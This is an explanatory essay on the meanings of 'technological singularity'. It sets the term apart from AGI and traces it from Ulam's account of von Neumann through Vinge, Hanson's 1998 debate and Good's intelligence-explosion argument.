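# The technological singularity as the point where change outruns human understanding and institutions, and how it differs from AGI

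## What does "singularity" mean when people talk about technology?

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technological progress, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or far-reaching that human life changes beyond recognition. AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI risks, defines it as a hypothetical future time when extremely fast progress radically changes the world, and warns that people have used the term inconsistently.

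Two definitions from the summer of 2026 show how inconsistently people use the word "singularity." On 25 July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defined the word as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Ten days later, the management consultant Ziad Alzaidi defined it in the Oman Observer's *The singularity and our institutions* (2026) as the point when AI speeds up discovery, software development and its own improvement so much that human institutions "can no longer reliably predict or absorb the pace of change."

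Either condition could come true without the other. Courts and parliaments could cope well with a machine that outperformed every living person if its owners released it slowly. A much less capable machine could spread through offices and schools faster than anyone could rewrite the rules. So it matters which condition a speaker means, but speakers rarely say. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI industry, complains in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the executives who announce the singularity "has actually defined what they mean."

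### Four usages

Most uses of the word fall into four groups. In the acceleration usage, the singularity is the culmination of ever faster technological progress, whatever drives it. The idea is that people use the tools they have to make better ones, so each round of invention shortens the next. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, illustrates this with the claim that the last 200 years brought more technological revolutions than the 20,000 years before them. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a 2005 passage by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, about a future period of change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life. Most such writers expect AI to drive the acceleration, but a long enough run of breakthroughs in biology would also fit this usage.

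In the horizon usage, the singularity is the point beyond which humans can no longer foresee or understand what happens. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), summing up this school of thought, explains the reasoning with chess. You could predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move only if you played at its level, and likewise you could predict what a superhuman mind would do only if you were at least as intelligent. But a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still say with some confidence who will win, so the argument doesn't rule out knowing something about the result.

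A third group of writers uses "singularity" for the moment machines match or pass human intelligence, which ties the word to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined below. The New Yorker used it this way in 2011, in a passage recorded in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*. Computers had mastered tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in turn, and the singularity was the moment when AI would become at least as strong as humankind. Deciding whether it has arrived then means comparing machines with people. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, deny that humans and machines can be placed on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They add a second requirement, that the machine repeatedly improve itself, and conclude that Altman is wrong on both counts.

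Altman may not have meant what they took him to mean. A year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he had described a smooth exponential curve of progress, on which people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. That is much closer to the acceleration usage, which the lack of a common ladder would not undermine.

Alzaidi's definition belongs to the institutional usage, in which the singularity is the point at which technology changes faster than human institutions can respond. Jefferson Public Radio's *The Singularity Is Not Near—It's Already Here* (2026) gives the example of schools that prepare students for jobs that will probably have disappeared by the time they graduate. This could happen without a machine as intelligent as a person, if the labour market changed faster than the curriculum. Alzaidi's definition includes AI as the cause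 of the problem, but he judges whether the singularity has come by the condition of the institutions.

People who agree on a usage can still disagree about whether the singularity is a moment or a stretch of years. Kurzweil defines it as a period, but he also dates it to 2045. Altman wrote in his essay that the singularity "happens bit by bit." A gradual singularity is harder to recognise. It is also harder to deny because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, anyone who expects one can treat each new thing AI does as another sign that it has begun.

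### Where the metaphor comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) puts it, the function has shot off toward infinity. For example, the fraction 1/x does this as x approaches zero. In a black hole, the singularity is the place where gravity becomes so strong that physicists' equations for space and time stop making sense. *Is This the Singularity?* compares this to dividing by zero.

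The acceleration usage draws mainly on the mathematical picture of a curve that climbs ever more steeply, though whether any real curve of progress behaves like 1/x is a separate question. The horizon usage draws on the black hole, but strictly speaking it refers to the event horizon rather than the singularity. The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity, and no light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Altman used this image when he opened his 2025 essay by declaring that humanity was "past the event horizon". The AGI and institutional usages take little from mathematics or physics beyond the general sense of a break.

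### The terms around the word

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Definitions differ on how well the system must perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Fortune (2025) loosely defines AGI as "human-or-better intelligence". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 of an AI that can do everything any human being can do. That standard is far stricter, because a system that failed at even one such task would not meet it.

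Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the best humans in nearly every field. A program that did the ordinary work of an accountant, a translator and a chemist might count towards AGI, but that alone wouldn't make it superintelligent.

The best-known argument for how AGI could lead to a singularity comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in a 1965 passage reprinted in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). Good supposed a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this runaway improvement an intelligence explosion.

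His steps establish that improvement could continue without human designers, but not that it would run away. For that, each improvement has to bring about enough further improvement. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which growth takes off only if each advance triggers, on average, more than one further advance of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one initial advance would lead to 0.9 more, those to 0.81 more, and so on, for a total of about ten before the process died out. With an average slightly above one, the total would keep growing until the machines ran into physical limits.

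Recursive self-improvement is AI repeatedly building more capable successors with little or no human help. Good's argument relies on this process, while "intelligence explosion" is a claim about how fast it would go. AISafety.info notes that recursive self-improvement could be gradual, or at least begin that way. It also comes in degrees. In a 2025 essay, Altman called the use of AI tools to help researchers build better AI a "larval version" of it. As of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, the industry had not reached the full version, since humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

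In the institutional usage of "singularity", an institution is a lasting body or set of rules through which people decide together, such as a legislature, court, regulator, firm or school. Institutional lag is the delay between a technological change and the response of the institutions it affects.

Lag alone is not a singularity in any of the four usages. Institutions nearly always respond after the event, and whether they fall hopelessly behind depends on how the delay compares with the interval between changes. Suppose a regulator needs three years to deal with each new technology and can handle only one at a time. If a new technology arrives every ten years, the regulator is late each time but catches up. If one arrives every year, after nine years the regulator has dealt with three and has a backlog of six, which keeps growing. Hiring more staff to handle several at once would clear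 the backlog, but each rule would still come three years late, and by then the makers might have replaced the product it covers.

### Three ways to outrun human understanding

Writers of every school say that the singularity involves change that outruns human understanding. This can mean that nobody can predict the outcome. It can also mean that there is already too much knowledge for any one person to keep up with, even though someone understands each part. Or it can mean that institutions cannot respond in time, which may happen even when their members understand the situation well.

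In medicine, prediction, understanding and regulation can each fail without the others failing. For example, when a company begins a trial of a new drug, nobody can say whether it will work. But a doctor can understand the result in an afternoon, and regulators are not behind either. They require the trial because nobody can predict the outcome.

No doctor can remember the known side effects and interactions of every licensed medicine. But the effects of documented interactions are understood, and hospitals manage the volume with pharmacists, reference works and software. In modern life, one person often can't keep up with everything, and people usually handle this by dividing the work among many.

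The trade in new recreational drugs shows that institutions can fall behind even when people understand what is happening. When a legislature bans a compound by name, chemists alter the molecule slightly so that the ban no longer covers it, and sell the new version. Police, doctors and legislators expect this and understand it, but amending the list takes months, and by then the sellers have moved on to another variant. Some countries have responded by banning whole families of substances, which shortens the delay without requiring anyone to know more chemistry.

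The same differences appear in what people say about AI. Vinge's discarded models concern prediction. Jack Clark (2026), a founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes the singularity in his newsletter *Import AI 477* as progress so quick "that it is hard for humans to keep up", which sounds more like the doctor and the list of interactions. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, gives an example from six days in November 2026, when people working with AI announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computational complexity, a proposal in quantum gravity and the likely name of the artist behind an anonymous sketchbook of 1808. Bauschard urges care with these claims. Hardly anyone has the training to judge all of them, but mathematicians could check the proofs while historians examined the sketchbook. That would take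 time, and if new claims arrived faster than specialists could check them, institutions would also struggle to keep up.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology executive at Google, was talking about collective response when he wrote, in a post quoted by Axios, that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing." He could be right even if every step of that advance were predictable. Jefferson Public Radio, by contrast, discusses people's biological capacity to adapt and, in the next sentence, institutions that buckle under the strain. It treats the two problems as though one led to the other, but the case of the licensed medicines suggests that this need not happen.

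Alzaidi's definition in the Oman Observer combines two of the meanings by describing institutions that can neither predict the pace of change nor absorb it. Read strictly, it would not apply to a government that had no idea what AI would do next but had good procedures for coping with surprises, as medicines regulators do. Two sentences later he restates the idea as progress that moves faster than institutions can adapt, which omits the requirement about prediction.

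## What did von Neumann mean by a singularity in human history?

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through a memorial article about John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who created much of game theory and helped develop both the computer and the atomic bomb. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in 1957. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) briefly mentions a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life." Ulam writes that because of this, humanity appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

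The sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation. He puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence just before it, but here he uses none, gives no date and doesn't say which of them said what. Even the word "singularity" might be Ulam's. On the next page he also uses a mathematical metaphor, describing von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. But he remembers von Neumann making ironic remarks about history in mathematical form too, so either man could have come up with the image.

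When Vinge cited the passage in 1993, he said that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann. Forbes, however, printed the sentence as von Neumann's own and dated it 1958, the year after he died, as Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological singularity* also says he used the term in 1958.

Ulam mentions technology and "the mode of human life" but not machine intelligence, although a few pages later he describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system. Broderick (2012) complains that people often cite Ulam's brief account of the conversation to deny Vinge credit for his pioneering work on the singularity. Broderick is right as far as minds greater than ours are concerned, because Ulam's sentence doesn't mention them.

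It is also unclear what would end. "Human affairs, as we know them" could stop because people died out, began to live under different governments, or came to care about different things. The last reading seems slightly more likely, because just before this remark Ulam quotes von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future."

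### A definition without a source

Some writers credit von Neumann with a second definition of the singularity, as the moment beyond which technological progress "will become incomprehensibly rapid and complicated." No primary source for it has been found. The words appear neither in Ulam's account of the conversation nor in von Neumann's 1955 essay on technology. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, called it von Neumann's "alleged definition" and cited no source. Danaylov (2025), in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, called it von Neumann's "own working definition", still without a source. Global Advisors (2026), a consultancy, says von Neumann described the singularity this way "later", implying a separate occasion.

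The most likely origin is a set of conference slides. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) compares Vinge's own idea of the singularity with several other radical changes, including fire, the printing press and "the notion that tech progress may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid." Next to this last item, Vinge referred readers to Ulam, whose passage he was describing in his own words. Someone may later have mistaken the description for a quotation and reworded it slightly, but nobody has shown that this happened, and an older version may still turn up.

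The unsourced wording changes what von Neumann seems to have been worried about. Ulam says that human affairs could not continue as before, but he doesn't say that people would fail to understand what was happening to them. Danaylov concludes in 2025 that the warning was about "the end of predictability itself", which would make von Neumann a founder of the horizon usage. That conclusion relies on the unsourced definition.

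Von Neumann did worry about how much one person can know. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that nobody could still know more than a third of pure mathematics in any depth. But mathematicians can cope with that by specialising, much as hospitals divide up the work of tracking drug interactions.

### Essential singularities and poles

Ulam's phrase is also a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, which one can picture as points on a plane. The familiar kind of singularity is called a pole. A function such as 1/z has a pole at zero because it grows without limit as z approaches zero along any path.

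Near an essential singularity, a function's behavior depends on the direction of approach. The Axiom Academy, a site that teaches mathematics, illustrates this with the function e^(1/z), where e is a constant of about 2.718. As z approaches zero from the right, the function grows without bound. It is about 22,000 at z = 0.1, and at z = 0.01 it has 44 digits before the decimal point. As z approaches from the left, the function shrinks toward zero, and at z = −0.1 it is below 0.00005. Along the vertical axis of the complex plane, its size stays at 1 while its value moves around a circle faster and faster.

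Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, however small a neighbourhood one chooses. This is the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, which Weisstein states in *Weierstrass-Casorati Theorem*. For example, the function e^(1/z) equals 5 whenever 1/z is the natural logarithm of 5 plus a whole multiple of 2πi, where i is the square root of −1. One such point lies about 0.15 from zero, another about 0.0016, and infinitely many lie closer still. The same is true of every other value except zero, which the function approaches but never reaches. By Picard's theorem, a stronger result given in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point*, a function can have at most one such exception near an essential singularity.

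Someone close to a pole in history would at least know that some quantity was becoming enormous, whereas close to an essential singularity almost anything could come next. An essential singularity would therefore suit the horizon usage, and two mathematicians would certainly have known the term. But nothing shows that von Neumann intended the technical sense, and "essential" is also an ordinary English word for "fundamental". The technical sense also fits history awkwardly, because people move through time along a single line, and along one line a function can behave simply near an essential singularity. For example, e^(1/z) approaches zero as z approaches zero from the left.

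Global Advisors discusses von Neumann's "essential singularity" using a growth equation whose solution goes to infinity on a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a pole, which is a different kind of singularity from an essential one. The consultancy adds that von Neumann was probably not making a claim about a literal curve.

### What worried him in 1955

Von Neumann's own writing is better evidence of what he feared. In June 1955, while serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission, he published the essay *Can We Survive Technology?* in Fortune magazine (von Neumann, 1955). In it he describes a growing crisis, though he never uses the word "singularity." He attributes the crisis to the world in which technology must develop, which has become "both undersized and underorganized."

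Von Neumann begins by observing that since the eighteenth century, cheaper energy, better controls and quicker communications had each made the other two more effective. People mostly used the extra speed of their machines to do larger things in the same time, he argues, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits determine how long most activities take. A merchant with a railway and a telegraph, for example, could trade across a continent instead of a county.

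Political and economic units grew along with the operations. As long as there was more territory to reach and small units could merge into bigger ones, the world could absorb the strains technology produced. Von Neumann called this room for expansion a "safety factor". The room would run out when operations covered the whole earth, and he thought they nearly did.

Von Neumann's first evidence came from war. He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to be adequate military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Nuclear weapons increased the danger, because a minor invention might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

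Von Neumann expected peaceful technologies to have the same worldwide reach, with climate control as his most striking example. A microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over polar ice could melt it, for about what it had cost to develop the railways. But measures in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, and it wasn't obvious which regions would gain or suffer. He thought such technologies conflicted with geography and the "institutions based thereon".

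Von Neumann was too optimistic about what engineers would achieve. He thought that within a few decades people would probably be able to intervene deliberately in the climate, and that energy might be as free as air. But his argument doesn't depend on those forecasts, only on there being technologies whose effects cross borders. He mentions a better example in passing when he says that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

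### Why he rejected prohibition

Von Neumann gives several reasons why banning the most dangerous technologies would fail. The branches of science and technology depend on one another so heavily that only ending all technological progress would work in the long run. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related to separate. Governments had managed to keep military science separate from open science for perhaps five years at a time, but a ban would have to be permanent.

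A ban would also have to cover the whole world, because any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. But an authority able to enforce it worldwide could exist only if nations had already resolved their conflicts. Von Neumann gives most weight to a cultural obstacle, that people in an industrial civilisation would not accept such restraint unless the disasters they feared had already happened, and that even the recent wars had not disillusioned them enough.

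These are good reasons to doubt that a ban could be permanent, but they are weaker objections to a temporary one. Von Neumann ends by asking whether people can make the necessary adjustments fast enough. If speed is the difficulty, even a five-year ban could be valuable.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted the will to do so would last. The revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. That left what he called "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He believed the world would need new political forms and procedures, but he declined to design them. Experience had shown that nobody could predict how technology would transform political and social relationships, and that most first guesses were wrong. He asked instead for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

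### How far the essay explains Ulam's sentence

The essay makes an institutional reading of Ulam's sentence plausible. Both describe accelerating technology, and neither mentions machines that outthink people. The essay also gives a reason human affairs might not continue in their familiar form. Technology had outgrown the nation state, and something else would have to take over part of the state's work. In the closing passage, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, von Neumann asks whether people can make the adjustments "with the necessary speed," a question a supporter of the institutional usage could also ask today.

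But much of the essay is about the size of countries. If all invention had stopped in 1955, nuclear weapons would still have threatened every country, and each would still have been too small to protect itself. Governments would have had more time to build something larger, but waiting alone would have solved nothing. In the institutional usage, the problem is speed, and even a regulator with worldwide authority can fall behind. Von Neumann connects the two problems when he says that expansion can no longer absorb further acceleration. He doesn't say how much acceleration would be too much, or that institutions would at some point fail for good.

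The essay is also more hopeful than Ulam's account. Ulam writes of a limit beyond which human affairs could not continue, while von Neumann says that humanity has faced similar tests before and seems able to come through them "after varying amounts of trouble." He may have been gloomier in conversation, since Ulam remembers him thinking after the Second World War that another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam gives no date for their talk about a singularity, so nobody can tell whether it came before or after the essay, or whether it concerned the same problem. Someone who favoured the horizon usage could also find support in the essay, where von Neumann says that political transformations are unpredictable.

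It is also unclear how von Neumann saw computers. In the essay he discusses them under automation, as machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that would help run factories and plan logistics. But Spinney (2021), in *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors*, relates that in 1945 he told his wife Klari that the computer would one day be more important than the bomb, and potentially more dangerous, so he may have had more in mind than factories. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that the incomprehensibly fast progress he took von Neumann to have envisioned probably wouldn't happen without minds smarter than ours.

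## How did Vernor Vinge tie the word to minds greater than ours?

Vinge connected the word with superhuman minds the first time he used it. In a 2001 interview with the science-fiction magazine Locus, which SF Dictionary excerpts, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" at a scientific panel in 1982. It struck him there that if a machine ever matched human intelligence, things would very soon be very different. The "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable."

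Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity." He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, after which people could no longer understand the world.

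In 1983 Vinge drew his evidence from his own work as a science-fiction writer. He wrote that writers in the genre could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. This is good evidence about novels, but some kinds of planning need less detail. A novelist has to know what people will want and how they will spend their days, while someone planning a reservoir needs only a rough idea of how many people will drink from it.

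### The case he made in 1993

Vinge set out the argument at greater length in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. He named four routes to an intelligence greater than a human being's:

- Engineers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might wake up, together with the people using it.
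- People and computers might become so closely connected that one could reasonably call the users superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge grouped networks and close human–computer links as "intelligence amplification", and thought them very likely an easier route than pure AI, because human brains already embody solutions to the hardest problems. One of his suggestions was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but he was left unsure. Someone who read the paper for him had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite."

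Every route except the biological one depended largely on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge concluded from that trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had remarked to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, he allowed more time, saying it would happen within fifty years if his ideas were true.

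The date depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case Vinge estimated that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, engineers would close the smaller gap in about 15 years, around 2007, and the larger one in about 50, around 2042. The first date is near the start of Vinge's period, and the second is well after its end.

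Vinge then argued that progress would accelerate out of control once superhuman minds were driving it. He based this on how adaptation had sped up before. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, in which variations survive or die out. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a similar jump. They could also design more intelligent machines, and each generation might take less time to develop than the last.

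### The argument from greater minds to an unknowable future

Vinge told Wired that he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." His reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds greater than ours will shape the future.
2. To predict what such a mind will do, one must be at least its equal.
3. So humans cannot predict the future.

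Yudkowsky's chess comparison shows that the second premise holds for individual moves but not for the result. If a club player could predict a top program's moves, she could play them herself and be as good as the program. But she can predict that the program will win, and the stronger it is, the safer that prediction becomes. She can also be fairly sure that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

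The conclusion is therefore too strong. People might be unable to foresee how a superhuman mind would get what it wanted and still foresee that it would get it, provided they knew what it wanted. The chess player knows that the program is trying to win. If someone had secretly set it to lose as quickly as possible, its strength would mislead her about the result. A superhuman mind might have aims that nobody knows, and then the future could be as unpredictable as Vinge feared. But not knowing a mind's aims is a separate problem from being less intelligent than it is, and the people who build such a mind may have some say in its aims.

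The second premise also requires a particular kind of superiority. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that runs faster. A mind that ran a million times faster than yours would live through about 2,700 years in each of your days. You couldn't keep up with it, but given time you could follow any one of its thoughts. He contrasted this with "strong superhumanity", a mind of higher quality, and doubted that speed alone would produce it, since a dog that thought very fast for a thousand years would probably gain no human insight. Only strong superhumanity would put the future beyond understanding, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to describe precisely. A weakly superhuman mind could still overwhelm a court or a regulator with the amount of work it produced.

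### What Hanson's critics objected to

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's version of the singularity. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join a two-week argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

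Vinge noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds, while Hanson's commentators most often attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson himself held that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. If so, a person could understand a superhuman mind much better than a goldfish can understand a person, because a goldfish can't think abstractly at all.

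Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he now saw more merit in what he called a "more level-headed view". He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but have extraordinarily good intuition because of the vast amount of work done beneath it. He fell back on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past."

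He also denied that anything would become infinite. He had used "singularity" to mean a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a much weaker claim than the one in his 1983 article, that the world would pass far beyond our understanding, because people might still find the more complicated description.

The comparison with lower animals came up again in the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that even insects predict people well enough for some purposes. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom do try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches live off humans without understanding them. So people might draw a few simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds. This counts against the claim that such minds are "completely unknowable", but it isn't very reassuring,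 because the instincts that may help a butterfly escape a hand don't warn it that a farmer is about to plough up the meadow.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, thought of the singularity as a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent, so that nobody reaches it. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to someone who became superhuman. This limits the argument from unpredictability, because two of his routes to superhuman intelligence would enhance people, some of whom might then equal the minds they wanted to predict. He kept the word "singularity" partly because he doubted that they would still be the same people. He said that one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but that the change is so large that "horizon" seems the wrong metaphor.

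Once Vinge had dropped the literal claim, Hanson thought the main disagreement was about speed. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took him to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly in the hundred thousand years before the last century, while human brains ran at the same speed. It had also not accelerated much in the last century, even though computers became far faster.

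Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference, and that their total power might still be too small. Hanson answered that even if computers came to do most of the world's thinking, their total power would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney's reply reconciles Vinge's argument with the evidence, but he gives no reason to expect a threshold at any particular level.

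Hanson eventually complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." The complaint is mostly fair. In his 1993 paper, Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, then a few pages later said the same of the "intellectual runaway." By 1998 he regarded very fast change as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. But he never entirely dropped the idea that the singularity would be strange. Hanson later quoted Vinge's comments on an essay about the economics of the singularity, which praised its "spectacular insights" and added that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part.

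If superhuman intelligence is the only criterion for the singularity, institutions may already have met it. Damien Sullivan argued this in the debate among Finney and colleagues. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. A chief executive's decisions draw on more analysis than one person could do. Sullivan concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, language, money, writing and law had already brought about the singularity or were doing so. Vinge recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, probably the one where he first used the term, someone in the audience thought a version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. Vinge's own list of routes to superhuman intelligence includes networks together with their users, so it is hard for him to say why a large firm shouldn't count.

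### Riches "never properly absorbed"

Vinge cited Ulam's account of the conversation with von Neumann as a forerunner of his own idea, but he thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

This is close to a description of institutional lag, since a society that never properly absorbs its new technology has presumably failed to adjust its schools, firms and laws to it. But Vinge describes this as the outcome if there is no singularity. Someone who follows the institutional usage could take the same unabsorbed riches as a sign that the singularity had arrived.

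Vinge's usage doesn't exactly match the institutional one, because he expected progress to stop. He refers at this point to *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book in which the biologist Gunther Stent forecast the end of progress. Later in the paper, Vinge imagines progress ending early in the 2000s, when hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would own some very powerful machines and would probably think of the period as a golden age. In the institutional usage, the problem is that technology keeps changing too fast. If it stopped changing, a slow regulator would have time to catch up, so speed alone can't explain why Vinge wrote "never".

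The most likely explanation is that software becomes too complex to manage. In 1998 Vinge proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, so each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do. Engineers would keep trying to build large systems and keep failing. The Y2K problem, the inability of many old programs to handle dates after 1999, would be the first famous example. In the email debate, Vinge ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, after a very fast takeoff.

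Society could also lag behind technology in a world with superhuman machines. Finney suggested in the same debate that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could incorporate them. Some people would push forward as fast as they could while others hung back, which he called "social shear". Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way. He said there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and the rate at which they could absorb change had long been a limiting factor. If Hanson is right, unabsorbed technology is normal, and it could mark a break in history only if the backlog became far worse than usual.

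Vinge seems to have expected society to absorb new ideas and technologies faster as the singularity approached. In the 1993 paper, he wrote that radical ideas had taken decades to enter the culture when he began his career but by then took about eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination. Five years later, he predicted that new technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, even if they had invested heavily in old ones. He thought owners of the old equipment might see this as an enormous disaster.

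Vinge expected governments to fail to prevent the singularity, but he did not define it by that failure. He argued that even if all governments understood the danger and were in "deadly fear" of it, work towards superhuman intelligence would continue, because every advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that banning one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

*Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version of the paper, titled *Technological Singularity*, later in 1993. Stewart Brand, the issue's guest editor, wrote in his introduction to the paper that accelerating technology was already "distorting human institutions and expectations", whether or not a metaphorical event horizon lay ahead. Like Vinge, Brand distinguished the strain on institutions from the singularity. But he thought the strain was worth worrying about in its own right, while Vinge had mentioned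 unabsorbed technology only in a parenthesis.

In the 2001 Locus interview, which SF Dictionary quotes, Vinge again said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own, but he acknowledged more of a resemblance than before. He credited von Neumann with the idea that progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, and said that this much was like his own view. Ulam's sentence does not go that far. The remaining difference was the cause. Vinge's singularity happens because "technology creates something that is smarter than human," so a world that human inventions alone had made impossible to understand or govern would not meet his definition.

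## How did one word come to carry so many meanings?

Vinge's 1993 paper drew on two earlier texts. Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann used the word "singularity" but did not mention superhuman machines. I. J. Good described such machines in a 1965 article without using the word. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion to show that people in the 1960s had recognised some implications of superhuman intelligence. By 2010, some philosophers and AI theorists treated that paragraph as the core of the subject. Meanwhile, others were using "singularity" for a merger of humans with machines, and even for the switch from film to digital cameras.

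### Good's argument

Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design "even better machines" and so set off an intelligence explosion.

Good's premises show that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but not that it could improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design a better machine than any person can, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers also stated a condition missing from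 Good's paragraph, that each machine actually does what it is capable of. Even then, the improvements might shrink until they amounted to very little.

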